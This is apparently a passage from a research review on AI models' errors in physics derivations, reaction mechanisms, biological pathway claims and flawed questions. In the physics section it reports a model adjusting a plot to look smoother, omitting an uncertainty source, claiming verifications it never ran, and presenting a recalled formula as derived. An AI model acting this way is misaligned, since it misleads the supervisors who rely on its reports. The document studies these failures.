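In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for a quantity called the central charge, which in this problem depends on a parameter $\lambda$. The last expression in the model's calculation simplifies to a central charge of 2 for every value of $\lambda$. The model then mentioned "careful sign tracking (which many references confirm)" and wrote down the correct formula, $-12\lambda^2 + 12\lambda - 2$. This is a standard result, so the model had probably seen it in training. A grader who checked only the final answer would give it full marks despite the failed calculation.

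A bad derivation does little harm when the result is known and the model can recall the correct formula. On a new problem the model has no formula to recall, so its success on standard problems overstates how well it can derive results. If a model gets 50% of a test right and 30% of those answers lack a supporting derivation, it produced a sound derivation for only 35% of the problems.

Final-answer grading can also be too strict. Claude Sonnet 5 found the right solutions to one QFT-Bench problem but didn't put them in the box the instructions required, so Liu and colleagues marked the answer wrong. CritPt avoids some of these errors by handling formatting in a separate step.

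### Supervising a real calculation

Research problems, unlike benchmark problems, don't come with answers. In *vibe physics*, Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a new calculation over two weeks in December 2025. He chose a project that was suitable for a second-year graduate student and that he was confident he could do himself. The project concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the debris when electrons and positrons collide. The standard approximations break down at one point in its distribution, and the aim was to correct the prediction there. Schwartz gave the model only written instructions and edited none of its files.

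After three days Schwartz had a 20-page draft with professional-looking equations and plots. Its worst error was in the formula that the whole paper depended on, which splits the prediction into parts that physicists can calculate separately. The model had copied the formula from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz missed this at first because the formula looked natural, and he needed hours to confirm that it was the problem.

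Other faults resembled those in the benchmarks:

- The draft asserted that low-energy radiation changes the C-parameter in a linear way. A derivation from first principles showed that the change depends on the square of the momentum out of the plane of the event.
- The model kept going back to textbook conventions, even after Schwartz had it write down the unusual ones that the project needed. Kimi K3 made the same kind of error on QFT-Bench.
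- It left one source of uncertainty out of a plot because the resulting variations seemed too large, and then adjusted the curve to make it smoother.
- It reported that it had verified results that it hadn't checked. Some of its "verification" documents contained coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper.

The last two are worse than an ordinary invalid step because they corrupt the evidence a supervisor would use to find one. Agreement between a plot and a simulation normally supports a derivation, but not if the model adjusted the plot to agree.

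Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini models check Claude's work, and the systems caught many of one another's errors. He still found a few places where all three had missed terms. Standard tests in the field, such as checking that the formula reduces to known results in the right limits, exposed more bugs. Claude could run each of these tests in about five minutes, but Schwartz had to tell it which ones to run.

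The finished paper was correct, as far as Schwartz could tell, and contains a new theorem of a kind physicists rarely find. He estimated that the project would have taken him three to five months without AI. Models have contributed to other new results. Hugging Face mentions OpenAI's work with a version of GPT-5.2 Pro on the scattering of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Liu and colleagues cite a nine-loop scattering calculation from Anthropic, as well as contributions to open problems in mathematics.

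A model that gives an invalid derivation may still be able to solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected the central formula, and everything that depended on it, after Schwartz told it in two sentences which part was wrong and what to derive. The model was able to do the derivation but hadn't done it, and hadn't said so. It was unreliable, and an expert still needed several hours to find the error.

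In a second project, described in *Physics Is All You Need*, Nguyen supervised Claude models for 12 working days while they wrote about 2,100 lines of software for predicting how galaxies cluster. Nguyen logged 15 incidents relevant to supervision, and the models resolved ten of them on their own, including errors in conventions. The finished software agreed with an established program to within about 1%. Having that program to compare with probably made wrong results easier to notice, and someone deriving a new formula usually has nothing equivalent.

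## Invented reaction mechanisms in chemistry

A computer can check part of any proposed reaction mechanism, the step-by-step account of how a reaction happens, against rules that hold for every reaction. In each elementary step, bonds form or break in a single event. An intermediate is a species that one step produces and a later step uses up. Chemists draw curved arrows to show where each pair of electrons goes. Experiments usually establish the reactants and the product, and chemists infer the steps in between.

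An invented mechanism contains steps or intermediates that don't occur in the reaction, however well it reads. Every proposal must obey three rules:

- **Conservation.** Each step must keep every atom and leave the total charge unchanged.
- **Valence.** Each atom can form only certain numbers of bonds. Carbon forms at most four in ordinary organic chemistry.
- **Energy.** Each step must have an energy barrier that the molecules can cross at the reaction's temperature. If several routes are open, most molecules take the one with the lowest barriers.

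A program can check conservation and valence by counting. Checking the energies takes a quantum-chemical calculation or an experiment.

### A false mechanism for a textbook reaction

Methyl acetate, a simple ester, reacts with hydroxide in water to give acetate and methanol:

$$\mathrm{CH_3COOCH_3 + OH^- \rightarrow CH_3COO^- + CH_3OH}$$

The accepted mechanism has three steps:

1. Hydroxide attacks the carbon of the C=O group. Two electrons from the double bond move onto the oxygen, which becomes negatively charged.
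2. The C=O bond forms again and pushes out methoxide (CH₃O⁻), leaving acetic acid.
3. Methoxide takes a proton from the acetic acid, which gives acetate and methanol.

A false version of the mechanism could read as follows. Hydroxide readily attacks electron-poor carbon atoms, the methyl group on the ester oxygen is small and exposed, and acetate is stable once it has left. Hydroxide therefore attacks the methyl carbon and displaces acetate in a single step.

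Each premise is true, and hydroxide reacts with methyl iodide in this way. The products are correct, the atoms and charges balance, and no atom has too many bonds, so no check that relies on counting can detect that the mechanism is false.

An energy calculation exposes the error only if it compares the two routes, because the one-step attack is physically possible. Chemists use it with other reagents to remove methyl groups from esters, but with hydroxide in water its barrier is higher than that of the accepted route. An experiment can also distinguish the two by using hydroxide that contains the heavy isotope oxygen-18. The isotope ends up in the acetate under the accepted mechanism and in the methanol under the false one. Experiments on ordinary esters find it in the acid part.

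Counting does catch other errors in the same reaction. In *Learning Mechanistic Reasoning for Chemical Reactions with Large Language Models*, Dang, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn models in their prompts against putting the negative charge in step 1 on the carbon instead of the oxygen. With four bonds and a spare pair of electrons, that carbon would have ten electrons, but it can hold only eight. The models write molecules in SMILES, a text notation in which acetic acid is `CC(=O)O`. SMILES fills in missing hydrogens, so the wrong version also has one hydrogen too many.

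### Valid molecules and wrong steps

Models now rarely write impossible molecules, but they often get the reaction steps wrong. Xu and Zhang (2025) tested this in *oMeBench* on 196 reactions with 858 steps, taken from textbooks and databases. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the reactions, and experts had to correct 189 of them. The benchmark's figure of more than 10,000 annotated steps refers to a training set, which the researchers made by having Gemini vary the chemical groups in known mechanisms.

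Each model receives the reactants, product and conditions, so it doesn't have to predict the outcome. For every step it gives one of 30 step types and the structure that results. A program lines up these steps with the reference mechanism, allowing for missing or extra ones, and computes

$$S = \sum_k w_k\, t_k\, m_k$$

Here $t_k$ is 1 if the type of step $k$ is right, $m_k$ is 1 if the structure matches exactly, and each is 0 otherwise. The weights $w_k$ add up to 1 and are larger for harder steps. In the Nazarov cyclization, a four-step reaction that closes a ring, the ring closure has a weight of 0.57, so a model that gets everything else right scores 0.43.

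Validity is the share of a model's structures that RDKit, a standard chemistry program, can read as possible molecules. The percentages in the table come from a later version of the paper that includes models from 2026.

| Model | Valid structures | Step types right | Exact-step score | Exact-step score, hard reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 99.2 | 63.5 | 47.6 | 32.6 |
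| GPT-5.5 | 99.2 | 66.6 | 42.6 | 25.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.0 | 61.6 | 41.4 | 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.2 | 53.1 | 29.1 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5 | 90.4 | 51.9 | 23.6 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 83.7 | 20.3 | 3.9 | 1.6 |

Even GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote valid structures 84% of the time but got only 4% of the credit for exact steps. Valid structures are therefore very weak evidence that a mechanism is right.

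RDKit also reads each structure separately, so the validity score can't reveal an inconsistency between steps. In one case, a model was writing a mechanism for making a pyrrole, a five-membered ring containing nitrogen. Halfway through, the ring gained a sixth member, a carbon atom with no source. Both rings are possible molecules, so checking each one separately would not reveal the error. A program that counted atoms from one step to the next would have caught it.

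Xu and Zhang found that 35.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were invalid or inconsistent structures, 20.8% were skipped steps, and only 7.3% were impossible valences or charges. Across models, results were fairly good for substitutions and additions but worse for rearrangements, reactions of radicals (species with an unpaired electron), and pericyclic reactions (in which electrons move around a ring all at once). Mechanisms of more than five steps often lacked intermediates.

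Showing the models three similar reactions with their mechanisms raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 47.6 to 69.9 and GPT-5.5's from 42.6 to 65.0. Much of this gain may be due to copying, because the examples came from the training set, which the researchers built from templates based on the test reactions. Even with these examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about 30% of the credit and GPT-5.5 lost 35%.

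A written explanation can hide errors in a reaction mechanism. *ScienceArena* (2026), a benchmark of recent science olympiads, includes a problem about the rearrangement that leads to the natural product trigonoliimine C. Gemini described a plausible pathway but scored 0 out of 6, with wrong intermediates and a sequence of steps that didn't match the official one.

### FukuyamaBench

Dang and colleagues built a harder test, FukuyamaBench, from a Japanese workbook of mechanism problems. It has 319 problems and 1,997 steps. Set A covers fundamental reactions, Set B is at graduate level, and Set C comes from working laboratories. They checked that every reference step conserves atoms and electrons, and numbered the atoms so that a reader can follow each one through the reaction. For full mechanisms, they scored only the important intermediates and left out routine proton transfers.

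Gemini 3.0 Pro did best. The table shows how often it was right on its first attempt at three tasks: predicting the next step from a correct starting point, giving the full mechanism when told the product, and giving both the mechanism and the product.

| Set | Problems | Next step | Mechanism, product given | Mechanism and product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 49.8% | 44.9% | 22.3% |
| B | 131 | 42.9% | 20.6% | 7.8% |
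| C | 110 | 32.7% | 4.5% | 1.0% |

The score of 22.3% covers only the easiest set. Across all 319 problems, Gemini got about 9% right without the product and 21% with it. GPT-5 solved 10.0% of Set A without the product and less than 1% of Set C.

Set C remained almost entirely unsolved, even though Gemini correctly predicted about a third of the individual steps. The problems average about 4.5 scored intermediates. A model with an independent one-in-three chance of predicting each intermediate would get them all right less than 1% of the time.

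Part of the difficulty may be writing the structures down. While building the benchmark, Dang and colleagues gave Gemini a picture of each reference mechanism, along with the reactants, product and conditions, and had it convert the mechanism to text. It succeeded on 63 of the 78 problems in Set A but only 34 of the 110 in Set C, and experts corrected the rest. A model that can't reliably transcribe a mechanism would score badly even if it had worked out the right one.

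Newer models have similar trouble with a different test. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multi-Step Chemical Mechanism Prediction with Graph-Guided Preference Data*, gave models the reactants from patented reactions and asked for the full pathway. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote valid molecules 90.1% of the time but matched the whole reference pathway in only 10.0% of reactions. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures were 95.0% and 5.0%. The leading models of December 2026 are months newer and may do considerably better.

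### Writing electron movements in a checkable form

MechSMILES, a notation from Neukomm, Jončev and Schwaller (2025), in *Teaching Language Models Mechanistic Explainability Through MechSMILES*, prevents some of these errors by changing what the model writes. The model gives the starting molecules and the electron movements, and software works out the resulting structures. It has three kinds of arrow:

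- `(a, b)`: a lone pair of electrons on atom a attacks atom b and forms a bond.
- `((a, b), b)`: the bond between a and b breaks, or a double bond becomes single, and the electrons go to b.
- `((a, b), c)`: the electrons of the bond between a and b form a new bond between b and c.

In this notation, the first step of the ester reaction is

`[OH-:1].C[C:2](=[O:3])[O:4][CH3:5]|(1, 2);((2, 3), 3)`

The numbers label atoms. Hydroxide's oxygen (1) attacks the carbon of the C=O group (2), and a pair of electrons from the double bond moves to the other oxygen (3). If that pair didn't move, the carbon would have five bonds. Since the model can only move electrons, it can't add a carbon to a ring or lose a charge between steps.

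The false mechanism is just as easy to write. It has the same starting molecules, followed by `(1, 5);((5, 4), 4)`, and the rules also allow it. In one reaction that Neukomm and colleagues examined, the rules allowed more than 1,000 moves, but only a few made chemical sense.

The model has to choose among the legal moves. Neukomm and colleagues trained small models to do this, giving them the available reactants and the main product. The best model recovered the complete mechanism for 93.2% of the reactions in one dataset and 73.3% in another. These specialised models were tested on the kinds of reaction they had trained on, so the figures don't apply to general chatbots.

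Such a model can also help find errors in proposed syntheses. In one published route, it found no mechanism for the last reaction. The researchers traced the problem to a badly formed chemical name in the original patent, which had probably led software to draw the wrong molecule. With the right molecule, the model found a simple mechanism. But failure to find a mechanism is weak evidence that none exists. Before extra training, the model solved none of five real test reactions in which ozone splits a double bond, and its software can't handle radicals.

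### Testing the energy

*TSBench* (Xu and Zhu, 2026) tested models' proposals by calculation instead of comparing them with a reference mechanism. For each of 78 elementary reactions, seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had to build a three-dimensional structure of the transition state, the arrangement of atoms at the top of the energy barrier. Software then refined each guess and followed the energy downhill on both sides. A guess passed if one side led to the reactants and the other to the product.

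Models could make about six guesses per round, and at least one guess passed in 50.4% of cases. After two rounds of feedback, this rose to 66.8%, but no model got above 53% on the most complex reactions. In 72% of the cases still unsolved, the main fault was that the guess looked like a transition state but its path didn't connect the reactants to the product.

This test checks the energy rule better than counting atoms does, but only partly. The software used a fast, approximate method that left out the solvent, and a guess could pass no matter how high its energy barrier was. Such a test would probably accept the false one-step attack on methyl acetate, because that path connects the right molecules.

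### Are the models' alternatives plausible?

oMeBench and FukuyamaBench compare answers with one reference mechanism, and chemists sometimes disagree about mechanisms or describe the same one in different ways. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching may give plausible alternatives too little credit. The reference may also be wrong, as with some of HLE's chemistry answers.

One of Xu and Zhang's own examples supports the objection. A base converts a compound called a tosylhydrazone into an alkene, and the reference mechanism goes through a positively charged carbon. The model instead proposed removing a second proton and going through a negatively charged carbon. The expert reviewer called this "nonphysical", but it closely resembles the Shapiro reaction, a textbook route that tosylhydrazones follow with very strong bases such as butyllithium. The benchmark gave the conditions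 only as "base". The model's answer wasn't fully correct, because it left a negative charge off one intermediate, but its overall route was reasonable.

Zhang and colleagues also found cases in which chemists preferred a predicted pathway to the reference pathway. The predictions came from the researchers' own specially trained system. The cases were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens. When three doctoral students scored the system's pathways on a scale from 0 to 1, the average score exceeded 0.60 in only five of 11 reaction classes.

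This objection can explain only some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures on the patented reactions. The model gave the reference's main product in 52% of reactions and the full pathway in 10%, so it could have reached the right product by a plausible alternative route in at most 42% of reactions. In 48% of reactions, it got the product wrong too.

Some of that 42% is probably a matter of convention. Zhang and colleagues generated the reference pathways by applying 676 expert-written templates to the patented reactions, so a model could lose credit for combining two steps that the templates separate. Graph2SMILES, a small specialised model trained on these pathways, matched 33.5% of them. It may have learned more about the reactions, but it could also have learned how the templates divide them into steps.

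oMeBench has a second score that gives partial credit for similar structures, which raises Gemini 3.1 Pro only from 47.6 to 51.3. Slightly misdrawn molecules therefore explain little of its lost credit. This score still requires the reference's step types, so it doesn't reward a different route.

### Wrong mechanisms and confidence

None of these studies collected confidence ratings from the models, so they show that models often propose wrong mechanisms but not that the models were overconfident. Readers can't infer confidence from the wording of the answers either, because oMeBench's prompt requires a bare list of steps and forbids explanatory text, leaving a model no room to express doubt.

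GPT-4o is overconfident on the expert chemistry questions in GPQA, so it may also be overconfident about reaction mechanisms. But those questions are multiple choice, and a model's confidence may differ when it has to write six structures in a row.

On Set A of FukuyamaBench, Gemini 3.0 Pro gave the right mechanism and product in 22.3% of single attempts, but the chance of at least one success in eight attempts was 39.7%. Its answers to some problems were therefore right on some attempts and wrong on others, so a chemist who asked several times would have had a warning that they were unreliable. For the roughly 60% of problems that eight attempts usually failed to solve, a chemist would have had this warning only if the wrong answers differed from one another, and Dang and colleagues don't report whether they did.

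## Biological pathways asserted without evidence

A pathway claim is a statement that one molecule acts on another, in a certain direction, in a certain kind of cell. An example is "In B cells, the diabetes drug alogliptin inhibits the protein DPP4." Biologists join such claims into pathways that lead from a cause, such as a drug or mutation, to an effect, such as a change in a gene's activity.

A program can detect a false reaction mechanism if it loses an atom or a charge. This check does not work on pathway claims, because they leave out the atoms. Protein A might activate gene B, inhibit it or have no effect on it, and only experiments can show which is true. The answer can also change with the cell type, the species and the cell's history.

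Biologists can check the direction of a pathway's overall effect on paper by scoring each activating link as +1 and each inhibiting link as −1, then multiplying the scores. If a drug inhibits protein A, A inhibits B, and B activates gene C, the product is $(-1)(-1)(+1) = +1$, so the drug should raise the activity of C. This check can reveal a conclusion that contradicts the proposed links, but it can't show whether any of those links exist.

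A claim can also be true in general but false in a particular case. *BioMaze* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives an example involving BAMBI, a protein that weakens several growth signals. The question was whether BAMBI enhances or inhibits the cell division that a different signal, Wnt, promotes. The model reasoned from BAMBI's usual role and answered, without expressing doubt, that BAMBI inhibits it. The published finding was that BAMBI enhances it.

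### Four kinds of error

A model can invent an interaction, place a real one in the wrong cell or species, reverse its direction, or present an uncertain finding as settled.

*Towards Label-Free Biological Reasoning Synthetic Dataset Creation via Uncertainty Filtering* (2025) gives an example of an invented interaction. A model had to predict how suppressing the gene CD3EAP affects another gene, RPTOR. It mistook CD3EAP for calpastatin, which inhibits enzymes called calpains, and reasoned that overactive calpains would shut down a growth-control system. An expert found the later steps partly plausible, but they had nothing to do with CD3EAP. The paper lists this as a high-uncertainty answer, so a confidence check might have flagged it.

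*PertReason* (Kim, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes a case that shows why cell type matters. The compound IN1451 lowers the activity of the gene LZIC in myeloid cells and T cells but does not change it in natural killer cells, another type of immune cell. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, predicted a rise in all three and gave similar explanations each time. If it had predicted a fall in all three, it would still have been wrong about the natural killer cells.

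Models can make this kind of mistake very often. *Plausibility Is Not Prediction* (2026) tested models on whether a drug changes a gene's activity in a particular cell line. The right answer was "yes" 29% of the time, but in some runs the models answered "yes" more than 80% of the time, so at most about 36% of those "yes" answers could have been right. A drug and a gene may be connected through a general stress response, for example, without the gene's activity changing measurably in those cells.

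BioMaze includes a case where a model predicted an effect in the wrong direction. Some harmful *E. coli* bacteria inject a protein called EspF into human cells, where it binds the protein Abcf2 and activates enzymes that kill the cell. The model predicted that reducing Abcf2 would probably make these enzymes less active, as if Abcf2 helped EspF activate them, but in the experiment they became more active.

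One reversed link is enough to reverse the conclusion of a whole chain, but two reversed links cancel out. If a model gets the direction of each link right with probability $q$, independently, a chain of $k$ links gives the right overall direction with probability

$$\frac{1 + (2q-1)^k}{2}$$

With $q = 0.9$ and six links, the model reaches the right answer 63% of the time. It gets all six links right in only 53% of cases, and in another 10% it makes errors that cancel. The reference pathways in *PertReason* average about four to six links.

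*BIOME-Bench* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that language models sometimes present uncertain findings as settled. Ten models chose the relation between two molecules from a fixed list, which included "regulates" for effects of unspecified direction. When "regulates" was the right label, the models chose "activates" 3,626 times and "inhibits" 2,783 times. Some of these answers may be true, because each label came from a single paper's abstract and other research may have established the direction. Even so, the models often passed over the vaguer answer.

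### Reasoning about interventions

BioMaze has 5,100 questions based on more than 6,000 pathway papers. Many of the questions are about interventions, such as deleting a gene or infecting an animal. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B drafted the questions and checked the answers against the papers. Human experts then rejected about 60% of the remaining questions.

The models tested are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. On open-ended questions, GPT-3.5 got 67% right when the biological system was otherwise in its natural state, but 43% when researchers had already altered it in some other way. Larger models did better overall, but a gap remained. Zhao and colleagues suggest that altered systems are harder because textbook knowledge is less useful for them.

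They also classified 200 failures with the help of a doctoral student in biology. Most often, the model identified the right pathway but was wrong about what happened in it, as with Abcf2. The next most common fault was leaving out an important step or branch. In the BAMBI example, the model omitted BAMBI's interactions with three components of the Wnt pathway.

Models with access to a pathway database made faulty deductions less often and left fewer questions unresolved, but they still made serious mistakes. One such model predicted that *Salmonella* without the protein GogB would cause less tissue damage in the gut. The bacteria cause more damage without it, because GogB limits inflammation. The model added that the effects would need further investigation, so this wasn't a fully confident error.

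### Explaining measured changes

Biologists often start with a list of molecules that have changed in a diseased or treated cell and try to work out how the changes are connected. BIOME-Bench has 1,347 tasks of this kind and 11,578 questions about single relations, covering pathways in humans, mice and rats.

The ten models chose the right relation between 42% and 55% of the time, with GPT-5.2 scoring 54.7%. GPT-5.2's longer explanations contained only 37% of the links in the reference pathways, although a judging model, Qwen3-32B, gave them 4.69 out of 5 for factuality and 4.58 for causal reasoning.

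These results are compatible because an explanation can be accurate in general terms while leaving out most of the specific links, and a reader may not notice what is missing. The judge was fairly good at detecting errors. When Wei and colleagues put wrong molecules or relations into reference explanations but kept the text fluent, the factuality score fell from 5.00 to 2.21. The causal reasoning score fell less, from 4.92 to 3.17, so a false explanation could still earn more than half marks for its logic.

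### Fluent descriptions and poor predictions

*SC-Arena* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models describe cells with how well they predict how cells respond to genetic interventions. In one task, models described a cell in words, given its most active genes. In another, they predicted how gene activity would change after one of 138 interventions. A judging model with access to biological databases scored the answers from 0 to 100.

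The best general-purpose model scored 67.9 for description, but none reached 38 for prediction. The two tasks may not be equally hard, so this gap alone proves little. However, models that described cells better also did not predict better. Kimi-K2 scored 10.7 points higher than the much smaller Qwen3-8B for description, yet their prediction scores were almost the same (37.1 and 37.4). Cell-o1, a specialised model, tied with Kimi-K2 for description but scored only 24.2 for prediction.

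*Benchmarking of signaling networks generated by large language models* (Tewari, Dahl and Saucerman, 2025) found a similar weakness when models rebuilt three networks that specialists had assembled by hand. The models recovered 24% to 58% of the reactions, but their networks predicted the effects of interventions with only 5% to 26% accuracy. The hand-built networks had achieved 77% to 95% accuracy, according to *Benchmarking biochemical networks generated by large language models*, which uses the same kind of test.

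Newer models have trouble predicting gene activity even when they receive a relevant pathway. Kim and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol whether a gene's activity would go up, go down or stay the same. Its balanced accuracy (the average over the three outcomes) was 44.0% without a pathway and 43.7% with one, compared with 33% for guessing. The pathway made its explanations look much better, raising the share of reference links they included from 23% to 82%, but the model was largely repeating the links it had been given.

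### The PertReason audit

Kim and colleagues built their reference mechanisms by working backwards from experimental results. For each measured change in a gene, they searched databases of known interactions for chains leading to it from the drug or genetic intervention, and kept the chains whose signs multiplied to the measured direction. If the gene hadn't changed, they looked for a reason the signal would have had no effect, such as the gene already being almost inactive. The resulting mechanisms are inferences consistent with the measured outcomes.

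To assess these inferences, a biology expert compared 160 randomly chosen references, half about drugs and half about genetic interventions, with the literature. The expert looked for evidence for and against the links at each end of the chain, the mechanism as a whole, and its occurrence in the cell in question.

| Expert's finding | All 160 | Drugs (80) | Genetic interventions (80) |
|---|---|---|---|
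| Mechanism supported | 58.1% | 72.5% | 43.8% |
| Mechanism uncertain | 38.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| Mechanism unsupported | 3.1% | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| Links at both ends supported | 51.9% | 66.2% | 37.5% |
| Every required link supported | 26.2% | 33.8% | 18.8% |
| Evidence from the exact cell or context | 26.9% | 41.2% | 12.5% |

The expert used the label "supported" fairly generously, giving it to 93 mechanisms but recording evidence for every required link in only 42 of the 160 chains (26.2%). At least 51 of the supported mechanisms therefore had a link without recorded evidence. The 26.2% is probably too low, because the expert checked every link in only 100 of the chains. Contradictory evidence was rare, at 2.5%, and most of the doubtful mechanisms were unproven rather than shown to be wrong. A second expert might also have classified some mechanisms differently.

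Kim and colleagues then reviewed explanations that models had written for the same 160 questions. The review used fixed rules instead of a human expert, and the name of the model behind each explanation was hidden. It also included corrupted controls, which were deliberately false mechanisms whose links still formed a connected chain. Supported explanations scored 1, uncertain ones 0.5 and unsupported ones 0.

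| Source of explanation | Coherent chain | Unsupported claims | Overall support |
|---|---|---|---|
| PertReasonLM (trained on the references) | 0.569 | 0.047 | 0.869 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.541 | 0.087 | 0.769 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.578 | 0.391 | 0.569 |
| SUMMER (Qwen3-4B with retrieved knowledge) | 0.631 | 0.506 | 0.466 |
| Corrupted controls | 1.000 | 0.925 | 0.047 |

The corrupted controls scored perfectly for coherence but had almost no biological support. Among the real models, SUMMER had the most coherent chains and the least support. A reader who judged these explanations by whether each step led to the next would have preferred the false ones.

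The support scores may be too high. The expert's verdicts on the references average 0.775 on the same scale. PertReasonLM learned from similar references but scored 0.869, which suggests that the rules were more lenient than the expert.

### Marking against uncertain references

Suppose a model reproduces the reference mechanism for all 160 questions and states 95% confidence each time. The benchmark would mark every answer right, so the model would look underconfident by 5 percentage points. If only the mechanisms that the expert judged supported are true, 58.1% of its answers are right and it is overconfident by 37 points. If all the uncertain mechanisms are also true, 96.9% are right and it is underconfident by 2 points. The existing evidence isn't enough to tell whether the model is seriously overconfident or not overconfident at all.

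Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a real route from the drug to the gene can also lose credit for differing from the reference. The same mistake is possible in grading reaction mechanisms.

Other benchmarks have similar problems. BioMaze's answers come from experiments, but Llama 3.1 405B wrote the reference explanations with access to the answers. Its explanation for the protein BAMBI is less certain than the answer key, concluding only that BAMBI "may enhance" the effect of Wnt and that further research is needed.

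Two experts checked 50 randomly chosen BIOME-Bench items and found no errors, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. The experts were collaborators on the project, and they compared the items only with the papers' abstracts, so they couldn't tell whether the papers were right. The benchmark's own example appears inconsistent. It lists a drug that should reduce the activity of the gene CTSK alongside increased CTSK activity, and seems to mix results from treated and untreated cells.

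### Current models and their confidence

Leading models of late 2026 sometimes report that they lack evidence but still give the expected answer. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) altered the data in biological analysis problems to see whether models' answers would change. One problem required cells from teeth with deep decay, and the researchers removed those cells from the data. Agents running Claude Opus, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 all reported that the sample was missing, but still named VCAM1, the gene in the answer key, because of its known function.

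In another problem, the researchers swapped the activity levels of two genes. Claude Opus 5.5 found that only 1% of the relevant cells expressed the gene HES1, then chose it "by ruling those out, not because the data show it". The original answer key still gave the answer full credit. The models disclosed the problem, so these answers aren't confident errors in the usual sense, but anyone who saw only the gene's name would have had no warning. The behaviour isn't universal, because when the researchers swapped the data in a problem about how DNA folds, Opus's numerical estimates swapped as they should.

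In *Learning Scientific Trajectories to Predict Future Biomedical Discoveries* (2026), two cell biologists reviewed 240 AI-generated hypotheses about CAR-T therapy, which uses engineered immune cells against cancer. GPT-5 had rated all 240 as highly novel, but the biologists judged 37 (15%) to be both novel and biologically plausible. The other 85% weren't necessarily implausible, since a hypothesis could also fail for not being new.

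An unproven mechanism can still be useful if the model presents it as unproven. *DISCERN* (2026) tested whether AI agents can guide discovery. Its review step led to revised hypotheses that kept the observed association but treated the mechanism as something to test rather than as settled.

Few of these studies recorded the models' confidence. Igoe and colleagues did, but their models judged hypotheses rather than writing mechanisms. *VIALS* (2026) asked models to interpret images from the life sciences and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. For the seven models with enough ratings to compare, answers rated 4 or 5 were about 6 to 20 points more accurate than the rest. Even so, no model got more than 30% of its high-confidence answers right.

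## Questions that have no valid answer

Researchers turned the biology problem about decayed teeth into a flawed question, one with no valid answer as stated, by removing the cells it depended on. Any definite answer to such a question is unjustified, and it is a confident error if the model gives it without expressing doubt.

### The kinds of question and the right reply to each

| Kind | Example | A good reply |
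|---|---|---|
| Underspecified: a necessary fact is missing | A reaction has a rate constant of 0.02 per second at 25 °C. What is it at 35 °C? | Asks for the activation energy, or answers for a stated assumption |
| Contradictory: its statements can't all be true | A compound is 40% carbon, 7% hydrogen and 60% oxygen by mass. What is its simplest formula? | Points out that the percentages add up to 107% |
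| Physically impossible: its statements agree with one another, but a law of nature forbids what they describe | An engine takes 1,000 J of heat from a source at 500 K, does 700 J of work and releases the rest at 300 K. How much heat does it release? | Explains that an engine between these temperatures can do at most 400 J of work |
| False premise: it takes something untrue for granted | When hydroxide breaks down methyl acetate in water, why does it attack the methyl group? | Explains that it attacks the carbon of the C=O group |
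| Unsettled: science has no agreed answer | What is dark matter made of? | Says that nobody knows, and describes the main candidates and the evidence |

The question of what dark matter is contains no error, but it is unsettled. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes unsettled questions from underspecified ones. A user could make the rate constant question answerable by adding detail, but no detail they could add would reveal what dark matter is.

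A reply that suits one kind of unanswerable question can be useless for another. "The evidence is uncertain" is a good start to an answer about dark matter, but it is wrong for the compound, whose percentages certainly add up to 107%. The flaw in the engine question is the easiest to miss, because subtracting 700 J from 1,000 J gives a plausible 300 J.

### Missing data in physics problems

GPT-4 solved only 2 of 24 underspecified physics problems when Wang, Burkholder and colleagues tested it between May and August 2023 (*Examining the Potential and Pitfalls of ChatGPT in Science and Engineering Problem-Solving*, 2023). Bralin and Rebello quote this result in *AI Reasoning Models for Problem Solving in Physics* (2025), but they tested OpenAI's o3-mini on ordinary textbook problems, and it got 384 of 408 (94%) right on all five attempts.

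The 24 problems came from an engineering course in which students have to estimate or look up missing values. "Solved" therefore means that GPT-4 filled the gaps sensibly and got the right answer. Its answers mentioned missing information in only two of the 24 problems, and in most of the others it supplied values itself. It solved ten of 16 problems that gave all the data.

GPT-4 solved 10 of 16 problems that gave all the necessary data and 2 of 24 that didn't, but missing data explains only part of the difference. Wang and colleagues attributed 14 of the 28 failures to a wrong picture of the physical situation, eight to bad assumptions about missing data and six to calculation errors. One problem asked how strong a wall mount must be to stop a dresser from tipping over when a child climbs it. GPT-4 couldn't work out which point the dresser would pivot around, which it would have needed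 to know even if the problem had given every weight.

One of the two problems where GPT-4 did ask for data was how thick a layer of crude oil would have to be to drown a sea duck that floats with 20% of its body under salt water. GPT-4 asked for the duck's volume and density and the oil's density. But the volume cancels out, and the duck's density follows from the question, because a body that floats one-fifth submerged has a fifth of the liquid's density. In seawater that is about 205 kg/m³ (the paper gives about 260).

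When the researchers told GPT-4 to make estimates, it used densities of 950 kg/m³ for the duck and 850 kg/m³ for the oil, which would make the duck sink. A duck with a density of 205 kg/m³ floats on oil of any depth, with about a quarter of its body submerged. The question therefore has a false premise, which GPT-4 did not identify when it requested a fact it could have worked out.

Another problem asked how long a driver should take to stop from 10 miles per hour so that a coffee cup stays on the car's roof. The answer depends on the friction coefficient $\mu$ between cup and roof, which the problem doesn't give:

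$$t = \frac{v}{\mu g}$$

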